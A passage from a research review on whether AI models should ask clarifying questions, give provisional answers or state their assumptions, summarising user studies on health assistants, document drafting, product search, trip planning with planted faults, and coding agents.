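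The 130 participants, all in the United States, each brought a health question of their own and spent at least three minutes on it with each assistant, in random order. They were not told which assistant was the new one. They rated each assistant after using it and compared the two directly at the end. In the conversations that participants shared with the researchers, the Wayfinding AI's first response contained a question about 96% of the time, compared with about 10% for the ordinary model.

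| Aspect | Ratings of each assistant separately | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Relevance of its questions | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Tailoring to the person's situation | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Understanding of the person's goal | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
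| Efficiency | Wayfinding AI higher | Neutral |
| Ease of use | No significant difference | Neutral |
| Which to use for a future topic | Not asked | Neutral |

The result for the relevance of questions means little, since the ordinary model seldom asked any. The other gains are more informative, especially the one in helpfulness, which participants had no obvious reason to associate with questions. But the last row is a reason for caution about concluding that people want an assistant like this. Participants who had just used both found the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better at understanding them, yet showed no clear preference for using it next time. Google's summary describes an experience that "users prefer" over ordinary question answering, which fits the first four rows but not the last three.

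Perhaps participants thought they might prefer a quick answer on their next topic. The lengths of the conversations give this some support. Participants shared 119 conversations with the Wayfinding AI and 112 with the ordinary model.

| Average number of turns | Wayfinding AI | Ordinary model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 4.51 | 3.69 | 0.025 |
| Looking for the cause of symptoms | 4.96 | 3.29 | 0.0009 |
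| Other health questions | 3.43 | 4.44 | 0.105 |

Only people with symptoms to explain had longer conversations with the Wayfinding AI. They spent many of their turns answering its questions, whereas people using the ordinary model more often asked it to elaborate, changed the subject or stopped. Conversations about other health questions were if anything shorter, although that difference could easily be due to chance. A longer conversation may mean that people found the exchange worth continuing, or that the assistant took longer to get to the point.

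The main weakness of Study 4 is that the screen layout changed together with the questioning. The Wayfinding AI asked questions and had two columns, while the ordinary model mostly did neither. If people found the Wayfinding AI more helpful, that could be because it asked questions, because a separate column made the answers easier to read, or both. The layout may also have hidden a benefit, since an unfamiliar screen could have lowered the scores for ease of use. Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect the combined effect. Opinions split evenly in Study 3, where both layouts came with questions, so it is unlikely that people simply prefer two columns, but that evidence comes from only ten opinions.

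Separating the effect of the questions from that of the layout would require testing an assistant that asks and one that doesn't in both layouts. Even then, the Wayfinding AI's extra training and running explanations might have changed its answers. Study 4 compared questions and a provisional answer with an answer alone, so it did not retest the choice that participants faced in Study 1. The finding that people prefer to have the questions first is still based on ten people.

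### Whether an early answer spoils the interview

A provisional answer might do harm if people stop giving information once they have seen something plausible. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale. The study offered a symptom-checking assistant to Fitbit app users in the United States and randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One left the conversation to the user, as an ordinary chatbot does. Two worked through the questions that medical students learn to ask. The last two chose their own questions and had to keep asking for a minimum number of turns. They differed only in that one gave a provisional list of diagnoses at every turn, while the other gave a list only at the end.

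The researchers counted an assistant as accurate if its top five candidates included the diagnosis that the participant later reported receiving from a clinician. All four versions that asked questions were significantly more accurate than the one that left the conversation to the user. This includes the version that gave a provisional list at every turn (p = 0.003) and the one that kept its list until the end (p = 0.022). Seeing a list early evidently didn't prevent people from supplying useful information, at least when the assistant kept asking questions.

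The choice therefore depends mainly on how people feel about waiting, which accuracy doesn't measure. The experiment also provides little evidence about impatient people, because its results leave out anyone who gave up during the questions. About 40,000 people enrolled and 13,917 completed a conversation, though some of the others may never have started one.

People may give uninformative replies even when they have time to answer. In one conversation that a clinician rated as poor, the participant's whole opening message was "Fatigue". The assistant asked how long it had lasted, whether it came and went, how severe it was and whether there were other symptoms. The participant replied "Headache". The diagnosis, which the participant reported separately, was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder.

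### Questions before a draft

An assistant can draft a usable document straight away, and the user can edit it, so the case for waiting depends on whether the user's answers make the first draft noticeably better. In *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, Tix and Binsted ran a pilot with eight people, who completed the procedure fourteen times in total. Each time, the participant asked for a short document, such as an email or a CV, and answered three questions from GPT-3.5. They then rated two versions, one that used their answers and one that used only the original request, without knowing which was which.

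| Average rating (1–5) in Tix and Binsted | With answers | Without answers |
|---|---|---|
| Close to what the person hoped for | 4.46 | 4.08 |
| Useful | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| Overall quality | 4.31 | 4.31 |

Participants strongly agreed that they would answer questions from an AI if this led to better results (an average of 4.69 out of 5), but in the pilot, answering barely improved the results. Tix and Binsted report that participants did not find the questions annoying, but the published annoyance score of 0.54 can't be right, because the scale starts at 1. A researcher was present or on a video call throughout, which may have encouraged politeness.

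The answers brought the document slightly closer to the request, but the model often copied them word for word and added few ideas of its own. The version without answers sometimes surprised people with something they had not thought of. Participants also saw no point in supplying their own or their organisation's name in advance, because the version without answers left a labelled blank they could fill in later. If the user can fill a gap in a few seconds, leaving a visible blank in the draft is better than asking beforehand.

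In the larger study that followed in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, Tix (2024) changed the instructions to ask for more thought-provoking questions and more original documents, and showed participants the versions with and without their answers side by side. For 71 documents from 65 people, participants preferred the version with answers 41 times and the version without 25 times, with five ties. The questions helped overall, but in 30 of the 71 cases people answered three questions and got a document they liked no better. Another 14 of the 89 requests came from people who left before the end, and they may have been the ones who minded the questions most.

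Participants could then ask for changes to either version. Of the 36 times they did so, they preferred the version with answers 18 times and the other 13 times. This difference was no longer statistically significant, mostly because there were fewer documents. Leaving out ties, the share preferring the version with answers fell only from 62% to 58%, though its share for usefulness fell more, from 65% to 52%. It is unclear whether correcting afterwards works about as well as asking first, because everybody had already answered the questions, which may have taught them what to ask for when they revised the other version. A fair test of correcting afterwards would need people who had never seen the questions.

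### When people play the assistant

In Ma and colleagues' product-search study, the participants who played shopping assistants decided for themselves when to ask and when to recommend a product.

| What the customer had just done | Assistant asked a question | Assistant recommended a product |
|---|---|---|
| Greeted the assistant | 74.8% | 3.5% |
| Stated a need | 9.7% | 86.3% |
| Responded to a question or recommendation | Under 1% | 88.9% |
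| Revised the request | Under 1% | 97.1% |

The assistants mostly asked questions when they didn't yet know what the customer wanted. Once the customer had named a need, they nearly always showed a product. Ma and colleagues paid participants per conversation, which gave the assistants some reason to hurry, but a shop assistant would normally do the same.

The assistants asked more often when the search results were diverse. Questions are most useful then, because the request still fits many different products. The assistants asked less than a more cautious system might, but this doesn't seem to have done much harm. When an assistant recommended something straight after the customer stated a need, satisfaction averaged 4.49 out of 5 and 91% of customers found their product. When the assistant asked a question instead, satisfaction averaged 4.59 and 88% found their product. Since harder requests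 lead to more questions, the similar results may mean that the questions made up for the added difficulty.

Ma and colleagues conclude that a system should ask early and recommend late. Recommendations did do best later on, after a response from the customer, when satisfaction averaged 4.96 and 98% of customers found their product. But the assistants asked so few questions that many of those responses must have been reactions to an earlier recommendation. The results are equally consistent with recommending something as soon as the assistant has any information to base it on, then improving it from the customer's reaction. Customers were also less satisfied when the assistant took a long time to write a question. People seem to resent a wait more when it produces only another question.

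Whether a prompt should come before or after the results also depends on its type. *A Survey of Conversational Search* (2024) describes research on web search in which clarifying questions worked better before the results, while suggestions for a new query worked better after them. People who already have what they need can ignore a suggestion, so the system can wait to show it until they have looked at the results.

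### When a provisional answer is better

A provisional answer saves time for everyone who can stop there, and costs extra reading for everyone who can't. As an invented illustration, let r be the time it takes to read an answer, t the time it takes to answer the questions, and s the share of users whom the provisional answer satisfies. Asking first takes each user t + r. Answering first takes an average of r + (1 − s)(t + r), because those who aren't satisfied answer the questions and then read a second answer. Answering first is therefore quicker when

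s > r / (r + t).

If the questions take a minute, a provisional answer that takes 20 seconds to read needs to satisfy only a quarter of users to save time overall, while one that takes two minutes needs to satisfy two thirds. Long provisional answers therefore save less time, and they also hide the questions, as in Study 2.

This favours a provisional answer when a user asks about, say, treatments for a known condition, because a general reply already helps many people and the rest can see what is missing. For a message like "Fatigue", it favours asking questions first, because any early answer would be a list of guesses. Users seem to accept that wait if the questions are short and come one at a time. An assistant that both answers and asks should keep the answer visible, put the questions in a fixed place, and tell the user what a reply would improve.

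The calculation assumes that people who stop at the provisional answer are right to do so, but they may be settling on the first plausible thing they see. In earlier research on a skin-condition app, which Sayres and colleagues cite, people tended to fix on the app's example pictures. Asking first doesn't remove this risk, since Zheng and colleagues found that people spent less time reviewing a response after they had answered questions about it.

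A provisional answer also requires an interface that can present it alongside the question. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that a voice-only assistant may give people no way to skip a question. Such an assistant has to choose between asking and answering at each turn, and a listener can't skim a long reply to find the question at the end.

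## How being asked changes satisfaction, trust and checking

A clarifying question can improve an answer by drawing out a missing fact. It can also change how carefully people read the answer, whether or not the answer has improved. To measure this second effect, Zheng and colleagues planted a fault in two of every three responses and asked only half the participants clarifying questions first. None of the questions concerned the requirements that the faults violated.

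### The smart-lock task

Each participant's three decisions came from a pool of six scenarios, including installing a smart lock, renting an apartment and planning a night in New York. Every scenario had three parts, each combining a firm requirement with a preference that the request left open.

In the smart-lock scenario, the lock had to come with a keypad and be installed within a week, and a neighbour needed access for eleven daily cat-sitting visits, from the 12th to the 22nd. Participants read these requirements for at least 20 seconds, then pressed a button to send a ready-made request that contained them. The requirements stayed on screen beside the conversation.

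The assistant then asked half the participants about two of the three parts. The installation question asked whether they wanted to fit the lock themselves, and deal with the door if it stuck, or pay someone to do it. Both groups watched about ten seconds of simulated searching, then saw a response of roughly 200 words with one paragraph for each part.

Suppose a participant chose to fit the lock themselves. The installation paragraph recommended this in both versions. The correct version gave a completion time of five days, while the faulty version said the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The faulty version therefore matched the participant's answer but missed the one-week deadline.

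Other participants answered questions about the lock and the installation but none about access, and the fault was in the access paragraph. That paragraph proposed a seven-day access schedule starting on the 12th, which would leave the neighbour without a way in for the last four visits. Across the experiment, each fault appeared equally often in parts that a question had covered and parts that none had, so the comparison between the two doesn't depend on some faults being easier to spot.

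Participants finally either accepted the whole response or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask the assistant about them.

### Higher satisfaction but similar trust

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also saw less need to double-check the response.

| Average rating (1–7) in Zheng and colleagues | Questions | No questions | p-value |
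|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the assistant | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.043 |
| Assistant understood what mattered to me | 5.4 | 4.9 | 0.020 |
| Needed to double-check the plans | 5.1 | 5.7 | 0.009 |
| Had many requirements and preferences to keep track of | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.013 |
| Response was useful | 5.6 | 5.4 | 0.15 |
| Response was mentally demanding to evaluate | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.53 |

Participants rated the two questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort.

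The researchers measured trust in the assistant with three items from a standard scale, and the groups didn't differ significantly on any of them. Yet 81% of those who had answered the assistant's questions agreed that the questions made them trust the final response more. Perhaps trust in one response is different from trust in the assistant that wrote it, or perhaps people are poor judges of what has changed their trust. The study could also have missed a small difference, since by a standard calculation two groups of 90 have only an 80% chance of revealing a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

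*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) offers one reason why people might check less without trusting more: chatbot users can easily reword a request or look up a fact, so checking may be a routine that doesn't change with trust. If so, a trust questionnaire is a poor way to find out whether people still check.

### More acceptance of correct and faulty responses

Zheng and colleagues logged how long people spent on each response and whether they accepted it unchanged.

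| Behaviour in Zheng and colleagues | Questions | No questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the response | 55.0 s | 80.7 s |
| Average time deciding what to change | 60.4 s | 81.0 s |
| Opened at least one source | 37% | 46% |
| Accepted unchanged, all responses | 60% | 46% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct responses | 76% | 61% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty responses | 52% | 39% |
| Average confidence in using the response unchanged (0–100) | 68.1 | 61.1 |

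All these differences are statistically significant except the one in opening sources. The group without questions also took longer over correct responses (75.5 seconds against 53.3), so finding faults doesn't explain its slower reading. The timer started when the response arrived, so the figures leave out the time people spent answering questions and don't show whether asking saved time overall.

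Answering questions made people more likely to accept a response but barely better at telling correct responses from faulty ones. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct responses and by 13 for faulty ones. About 58% of the responses accepted unchanged were faulty in the group that answered questions, compared with 56% in the group that didn't. Because the group that answered questions accepted more responses overall, it accepted about 93 of its 180 faulty responses, compared with 70 in the other group. It was more satisfied, but also ended up with more plans that broke a requirement.

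How much this matters depends on how often an assistant is wrong. We can illustrate this roughly by taking the differences at face value and treating every change to a correct response as unnecessary. If one response in ten is faulty, the extra acceptance does more good than harm unless a missed fault is over ten times as bad as an unnecessary change. With two in three faulty, as in the experiment, the extra acceptance does more harm than good once a missed fault is about 0.6 times as bad as an unnecessary change.

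A drop in requests based on personal taste also partly explains why people accepted more faulty responses. People could ask for a change because they disliked a suggestion, and those who had already stated their preferences had less reason to. Such requests fell from 19% of all responses to 11%. A participant who sent back a faulty plan because they disliked the hotel, without noticing that lunch was at the wrong time, still counted as having rejected a faulty response.

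Measures that concern the fault itself are better evidence of whether people missed it. People kept the faulty paragraph in 66% of cases after answering questions and 57% without them (p = 0.12). Their written requests correctly described the fault in 30% of cases after questions and 38% without them (p = 0.14). When the researchers explained each fault at the end and asked about it, participants said they had noticed it in 40% of cases after questions and 50% without them (p = 0.075). All three differences point towards weaker checking after questions, but none is statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that people accept more faulty responses after answering questions, but only suggests that they overlook more faults.

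People's reports of noticing a fault should also be treated with caution, because they gave them after learning what the fault was. In 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed a fault, they had left the paragraph as it was. Some may have noticed but not cared enough to write a request, and others may have recognized the fault only in hindsight. Vague suspicion made almost no difference to what people did. They kept the faulty paragraph in 90% of the cases where they had only suspected a problem, and in 92% of those where they had noticed nothing.

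### Faults in the parts that the questions covered

Where the fault was mattered a good deal.

| Faulty responses in Zheng and colleagues | No questions | Questions, fault in another part | Questions, fault in a part they covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole response unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Described the fault in a written request | 38% | 37% | 23% |
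| Later reported noticing the fault | 50% | 43% | 37% |

Among people who had answered questions, the difference between the last two columns is significant for the first three measures but not for reported noticing (p = 0.31). In parts that no question had covered, they accepted and described faults about as often as people who had answered no questions. Nearly all the extra acceptance came from the parts they had been asked about. The pattern is clear, although Zheng and colleagues didn't test the first column separately against the third.

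People who had answered questions read faster, and their speed was the same wherever the fault was. Yet in the parts they hadn't been asked about, they caught faults about as well as slower readers. This makes it less likely that faster reading by itself causes people to miss faults. However, they may have saved most of their time on the paragraphs they had been asked about. The researchers couldn't tell, because they timed whole responses rather than paragraphs.

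This finding is awkward for designers. An assistant has most reason to ask about the parts of a task where a good result depends on the user, but after being asked, users seem least likely to catch a mistake in those same parts.

### Why people might check less

Zheng and colleagues favour a combination of two explanations. One is that answering a question makes the matter feel settled. In ordinary conversation, people use a question, an answer and an acknowledgement to confirm that they understand each other well enough to move on, which linguists and psychologists call grounding. Once the assistant has asked who will fit the lock and has used the answer, going over the installation again may seem redundant, even though the exchange settled only who would fit it and not whether the bracket would arrive on time.

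People also felt less need to double-check and felt they had fewer requirements to keep track of, which fits this explanation. Those ratings were about the plans as a whole, while people accepted more faults in the parts that the questions had covered.

The other explanation is personalisation. If a question had covered a part, the paragraph about that part followed the participant's own choice. For every other part, the researchers picked one of the two options at random, so the paragraph often followed an option the participant would not have chosen. People may skim a suggestion they like and look harder at one that seems off. This predicts the same pattern as the first explanation, both within the group that answered questions and between the two groups.

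A third possibility is that people read paragraphs about installation faster because they were already familiar with the topic from deciding whether to fit a lock themselves or hire someone. That would explain the shorter times, but it doesn't directly explain why they accepted more faults in those paragraphs. They may have read mainly to confirm that the response followed their choice.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because questions, personalised paragraphs and familiarity always occurred together. Another experiment could give one group a response that fits preferences they had stated weeks earlier, without asking them anything. A second group could answer questions and then receive a response that ignores their answers, and a third could read about the options without choosing between them. If only the people who answered questions checked less, whatever the response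 contained, that would support the explanation that answering makes people feel the matter is settled.

Answering a question could also create a preference that people then defend. The best evidence on this comes from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). Some of its 388 participants answered a language model's questions about their preferences, while others described their preferences in writing. The tasks included choosing news articles and judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Afterwards, the groups judged new examples in much the same way, so the questions didn't seem to have shifted their preferences. With only 20 to 30 people for each combination of task and method, a small shift would have been hard to see.

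Work on other conversational systems offers some evidence that people respond to signs of attention even when the result is no better. In *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024), a chatbot that referred to what users had told it the week before seemed more engaged and intelligent than one that didn't, but users were no keener to keep using it. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) describes an earlier study of voice search in which clarifying questions improved people's experience even when the search results were no better.

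Users' sense of being understood can also be a poor guide to how well the system has understood them. *PAIR* (2026) tested a conversational agent that estimates the user's emotions. Participants felt understood, with an average rating of 5.45 out of 7, and 14 of them valued its clarifying and follow-up questions. But the ratings had little relation to the accuracy of the agent's numerical estimates. Participants never saw the estimates, so they could judge only from the conversation.

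### What hypothetical decisions and two fixed questions leave out

Nobody in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues had to live with the lock. Someone whose cat depends on the neighbour's visits would have more reason to count the days. Earlier research they cite found that people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile, so real consequences might increase checking in both groups. It is harder to predict whether they would also remove the difference between the groups, since a sense that a matter is settled could be just as misleading when the matter is important.

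In other ways, the experiment made checking easier than it usually is. The requirements were on the screen, the instructions told participants to compare the response with them, and nobody could move on for the first 20 seconds. Even so, participants who answered no questions described only 38% of the faults. In daily life, people know their own requirements better than those in a brief, but they seldom have a list beside them. Two of the three responses in the experiment were also faulty, which is rare in daily life and might have made some participants more suspicious by the third.

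Because the number of questions was fixed, the experiment can't show whether asking more would reduce checking further. The effect might reverse if a long series of questions made the assistant seem confused. The researchers also chose good questions, generating three candidates for each part and keeping the one that two raters considered most likely to affect the decision, and poor questions might make people more wary.

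The questions were also all about preferences. An assistant might instead ask about the requirement, for example whether the lock could arrive a few days late. That would remind people of the deadline just before they read the response, and they might then check the response more carefully. Zheng and colleagues considered at the outset that questions could draw attention to a topic this way, but their questions seem to have done the opposite.

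A person could find every fault by comparing the response with the brief, without looking anything up. The effect could be different for an invented fact, or for a response that openly contradicts the answer the user has just given. Such contradictions are probably easier to catch, because people seem to look for their own choice in the response.

### Other evidence on effort and trust

In *Ask Before or After?* (2026), Jung, Ho and colleagues found that clarifying questions can increase trust and confidence but can also demand more mental effort, according to the summary by Zheng and colleagues. In the lock experiment, by contrast, questions left trust unchanged and took little effort. Participants there only had to pick one of two described options, which may be why so few found the questions a burden.

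Effort also depends on what people would otherwise have to do. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, participants spent up to five minutes either answering GPT-4's questions or writing a paragraph about their preferences, then rated how mentally demanding this was. Answering was no more demanding than writing, and usually less so, especially when the questions needed only a yes or no. In six of ten comparisons, the model predicted people's choices better from their answers than from the written paragraphs. A question about a specific case can bring out an exception that people don't think of when they write a general rule. For example, one participant wrote that a valid email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one that ended in .edu.

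That experiment shows that answering questions is easier than writing a full specification, but not that it's easier than what most people do, which is type a short request and see what comes back.

In Tix's larger study of document writing, 64% of the 65 participants felt that the AI was more engaged with their problem because it had asked questions, 74% said the questions made them think about the request in new ways, and 59% disagreed that answering was annoying. These figures agree with the higher ratings in the lock experiment and with the Google health studies, in which people felt that an assistant that asked questions understood their goal better. But everyone in Tix's study answered questions, so there was no comparison group.

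Most studies of trust in wrong answers concern features other than questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model. People relied more on answers that came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. In the lock experiment, clarifying questions had much the same effect on acceptance as explaining answers did in this study.

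Sources would have been little help with the lock, however. The faulty paragraphs reported their sources accurately, and the two-week delivery time was correct but too long for the deadline. Showing each requirement next to the part of the plan that meets it would address that kind of fault more directly than linking to a shop.

An assistant's manner can have a similar effect. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people could use fact-checking tools while searching with a chatbot, and 87% used at least one. They still agreed more often with a warm chatbot than with a less warm one specifically when it gave incorrect information, so being able to check evidently doesn't ensure that people check well. Clarifying questions may work partly in the same way as warmth, since they make an assistant seem attentive.

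Some questions do make people more careful. Zheng and colleagues cite Danry and colleagues (2023), who helped people recognise flawed claims by turning an AI system's explanations into questions that prompted people to reason about a claim. These questions direct attention to whether the answer is sound, rather than to what the user wants, as clarifying questions do.

An assistant could use both kinds. Before planning, it might ask who will fit the lock, and afterwards it might ask the user to compare the delivery date with the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest something similar for important requirements. They also propose that the assistant itself recheck the parts of its response that draw on the user's answers, because users are least likely to find faults there. They warn against simply marking a topic as "covered", because this could strengthen the impression that it needs no further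 attention.

Earlier experiments found that making people deliberate before accepting AI advice reduced over-reliance but led to lower ratings. A company that adjusts its assistant to maximise satisfaction would therefore tend to keep the questions that come before an answer and drop the ones afterwards that ask people to look again.

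## Stating assumptions and offering options instead of asking

Chatbots of the late 2010s often failed to understand messages. In *Resilient Chatbots* (2019), Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues used scenarios to have 203 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare eight ways a chatbot could respond when this happened. Some were already common in commercial chatbots, such as asking the user to confirm a guess or offering a list of options. Others were new and explained something about how the software had processed the message. Participants generally favoured options and explanations, because both showed some initiative from the chatbot and gave the user something to act on.

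These preferences may not carry over to underspecified requests. Users know when a chatbot has failed to understand a message, but when a request leaves something out, a current assistant usually produces a plausible result, and the user may never notice the gap. A stated assumption therefore helps only if the user notices it. Judging a list of options in a scenario is also less work than going through one in the middle of a real task.

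### When stating an assumption costs less than asking

The earlier rule for when to ask can be extended to stated assumptions. As before, p is the chance that the assistant's guess is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong result, q is the chance that the user gives a usable answer, and c is the cost of the question. Let r be the cost of reading a stated assumption, n the chance that the user notices when it is wrong, and F the cost of correcting it once noticed. The expected costs are then

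asking: c + (1 − q) × p × L

stating: r + p × [n × F + (1 − n) × L]

and asking is the better choice when

c − r < p × [n × F + (q − n) × L].

In the earlier example, p was 0.3, q was 0.8, a question took one minute and a wrong result wasted 20. Suppose the assumption takes six seconds to read and three minutes to correct. Stating it is then better than asking only if users notice at least 76% of wrong assumptions. Even if corrections took no time, users would have to notice 65%, so making the assumption hard to miss helps more than making corrections easier.

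The formula is only an illustration, and it ignores that a question might make people think of something new. But it shows that the most important thing to measure is how often people notice what an agent has decided for them, and the studies of agents give some idea of that.

### Showing an agent's choices while it works

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, began by interviewing 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten of them often watched the agent work to catch errors or wrong assumptions. This sometimes worked, as when one person saw that the agent was looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most found the running record of the agent's reasoning hard to follow, and one gave up on evaluating it and said, "I basically trust it."

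Such a record contains many of the agent's assumptions, but people couldn't pick them out. They also didn't want an assistant to force the important ones on them, and one participant expected to react to a prominent prompt with "don't tell me what to do".

The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, therefore built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the main agent's chat. Short lines of text under the panel describe choices the agent made that the user's request didn't specify. If someone asks for a web tool to organise a potluck dinner, for example, a line might show that the agent has picked a formula for calculating the number of dishes from the number of guests. Clicking on the line opens a "decision card" with the relevant code. Other lines suggest additions, such as a way to track allergies. The user can ignore all of this, ask the panel about it, or draft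 an instruction for the main agent.

Sixteen other people tried Sidecar. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. Each person did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without, and the researchers deliberately left the task descriptions underspecified.

| Median rating (1–7) in Pu and colleagues | With Sidecar | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.021 |
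| Noticed choices the AI made that I had not asked for | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.242 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.005 |
| My attention drifted while waiting | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.018 |
| Mental demand | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.003 |
| Effort | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.032 |
| Frustration | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.877 |

The second row is the most relevant to stated assumptions, and the difference there could easily be due to chance. The evidence that Sidecar helped people notice gaps in their requests comes from participants' comments. One said the cards pointed out choices that they had needed to make but had overlooked. Six discovered an unwanted choice while the agent was still working. One of these six saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised that they wanted something else, and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person did not understand what the agent was doing until the finished screen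 appeared.

The survey question may also be a poor way to detect this benefit. People can't count the choices they have missed, so someone who overlooks most of them may still feel quite observant. The median rating of 5 without Sidecar therefore doesn't mean that people noticed most of what the agent decided.

Mental demand doubled, and the increase remains significant after a correction for the number of survey questions, whereas the rise in effort does not. Pu and colleagues found that participants welcomed some of the extra thinking because it was about the task itself. They were less happy to work out what a suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's work. Suggestions that looked more than one step ahead were particularly tiring, as were those that came in quick succession. One participant was still following up one idea when the next appeared, and described being stuck in a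 loop of thinking ahead.

Which assumptions the agent states also matters. A designer without a coding background saw details of an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent, but she would rather have known where it got the spacing and font. A long list of technically accurate assumptions can hide the one the user cares about.

Sidecar didn't make the agent slower. The median wait was 72 seconds with it and 76 without. The extra attention took time away from other activities, as the share of waiting time people spent in other browser tabs fell from 35% to 13%. They had used some of that time for shopping or texting, but also some for answering a manager's questions. Whether the extra attention is worthwhile depends on what else the person has to do.

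Participants opened 40% of the 112 suggestions and explicitly dismissed only five. They may have noticed more than they opened, since they could read the short lines without clicking. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the decision cards, because people without Sidecar had no side panel. Some of the new ideas may have come from chatting with the panel or from its other suggestions, and five participants said they were interested partly because of novelty.

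### Design questions compared with a written plan

Programmers can have Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write a plan before it changes any code. The plan describes the agent's design decisions, so it works much like a long list of stated assumptions for the programmer to correct or approve. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with a tool that asks about the decisions instead.

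The tool, Aporia, responds to a programmer's goal with yes-or-no questions, five at a time. For a website that manages submissions to a conference, it might ask whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. When the programmer opens a question, Aporia shows an argument for each answer and links to the relevant code. The programmer can add a comment to an answer, for instance that reviewers shouldn't know who the authors are either. Aporia saves the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank. It writes tests for each decision, and changes the website's code when the programmer tells it to.

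Fourteen programmers (eight students and six professionals) spent 25 minutes on a task with each tool. One task was to decide who could see which details of a submitted paper, and the other was to suggest suitable reviewers. Both tools used the same underlying model. Afterwards, the programmers described the rules they had implemented without looking at the code, and the researchers compared these descriptions with what the code did.

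| Result in Kasibatla and colleagues | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Described rules that the code contradicted | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Described rules that the code carried out | 94% | 88% |
| Rules in the code that the person didn't mention (mean) | 1.71 | 2.57 |
| Mental demand (mean) | 2.50 | 2.43 |
| Effort (mean) | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Frustration (mean) | 1.79 | 1.43 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. In one contradiction, a participant believed that people unconnected with a paper could see nothing about it, but they could still open the PDF. Kasibatla and colleagues estimate that such contradictions were 79% less likely with Aporia after adjusting for the task and the order of the tools, although the reduction in the raw percentages is about 61%. The statistical model they describe has no term for the individual programmer, even though each one contributed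 about ten rules per task, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is.

People who used Aporia made about three times as many decisions, yet reported no more workload. Recognising a decision when it is presented to you is evidently easier than thinking of it yourself. Nine participants said that Aporia raised points they had not considered. With Claude Code, seven began to doubt parts of their design only when they had to describe it in the questionnaire. One of them said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

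The plan set out what the agent intended, and people could object, but they approved it without taking in what it committed them to. The same can happen with stated assumptions in general, so n in the formula above can be low even when the assistant hides nothing.

Participants didn't always think carefully about questions either. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them, and others found certain questions irrelevant, too detailed or too obvious. People can answer a yes-or-no question by habit, unlike a question such as "Morning or evening?" The researchers chose the yes-or-no format because people in pilot sessions found writing out every answer too demanding.

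The greater accuracy with Aporia seems to contrast with the smart-lock experiment, in which people were more likely to accept faults in things they had been asked about. One difference is that Aporia kept people's decisions on the screen, where they could use them as a checklist. Ten participants said the Decision Bank helped them keep track, and it had the highest average rating of any part of the tool, 4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the questions.

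This makes it hard to say how much of the benefit came from asking. If Claude Code had put its assumptions into a short, editable list instead of a long document, programmers might have noticed more of them without answering any questions, but nobody tested that version. Many participants said they would prefer a tool like Aporia when they were unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for a small edit or a clear goal.

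### Whether people think of the alternatives themselves

When an AI system states an assumption, the user usually has to think of the alternative. "I left out the farms with missing records" may sound reasonable to someone who doesn't know that including them would have changed the result.

*Agentic Path Maps* (2026), from the University of Washington, examined this problem in data analysis. An analyst typically makes a series of defensible choices, such as which cases to exclude and what to adjust for, and different combinations can lead to different conclusions. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. The researchers asked participants what they believed about a question, showed them analyses by an AI agent, and then asked again. They measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is commonly defined as

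(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Someone who starts with an estimate of 10, sees an analysis that gives 50 and ends at 40 has a weight of advice of 0.75, while someone who adopts the agent's result completely has a weight of 1. The researchers looked at this weight for extreme results, where relying heavily on a single analysis is hard to justify because other defensible analyses would give more moderate results.

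When asked what they would try next, participants rarely came up with specific alternatives and stuck to the decisions the agent had displayed. The researchers conclude that even a valid result can mislead, because people anchor on the path the agent took. They propose that once the agent has finished, people should be shown other paths it could have taken.

This suggests that everyday assistants should state an assumption together with a concrete alternative. If an assistant says only "I assumed a non-stop flight", the traveller has to work out what else was possible. Adding "and one with a layover would be $200 cheaper" lets them see at once whether the assumption matters to them. This is close to offering options, but the user needs to act only if the default is wrong.

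### Options that come with a recommendation

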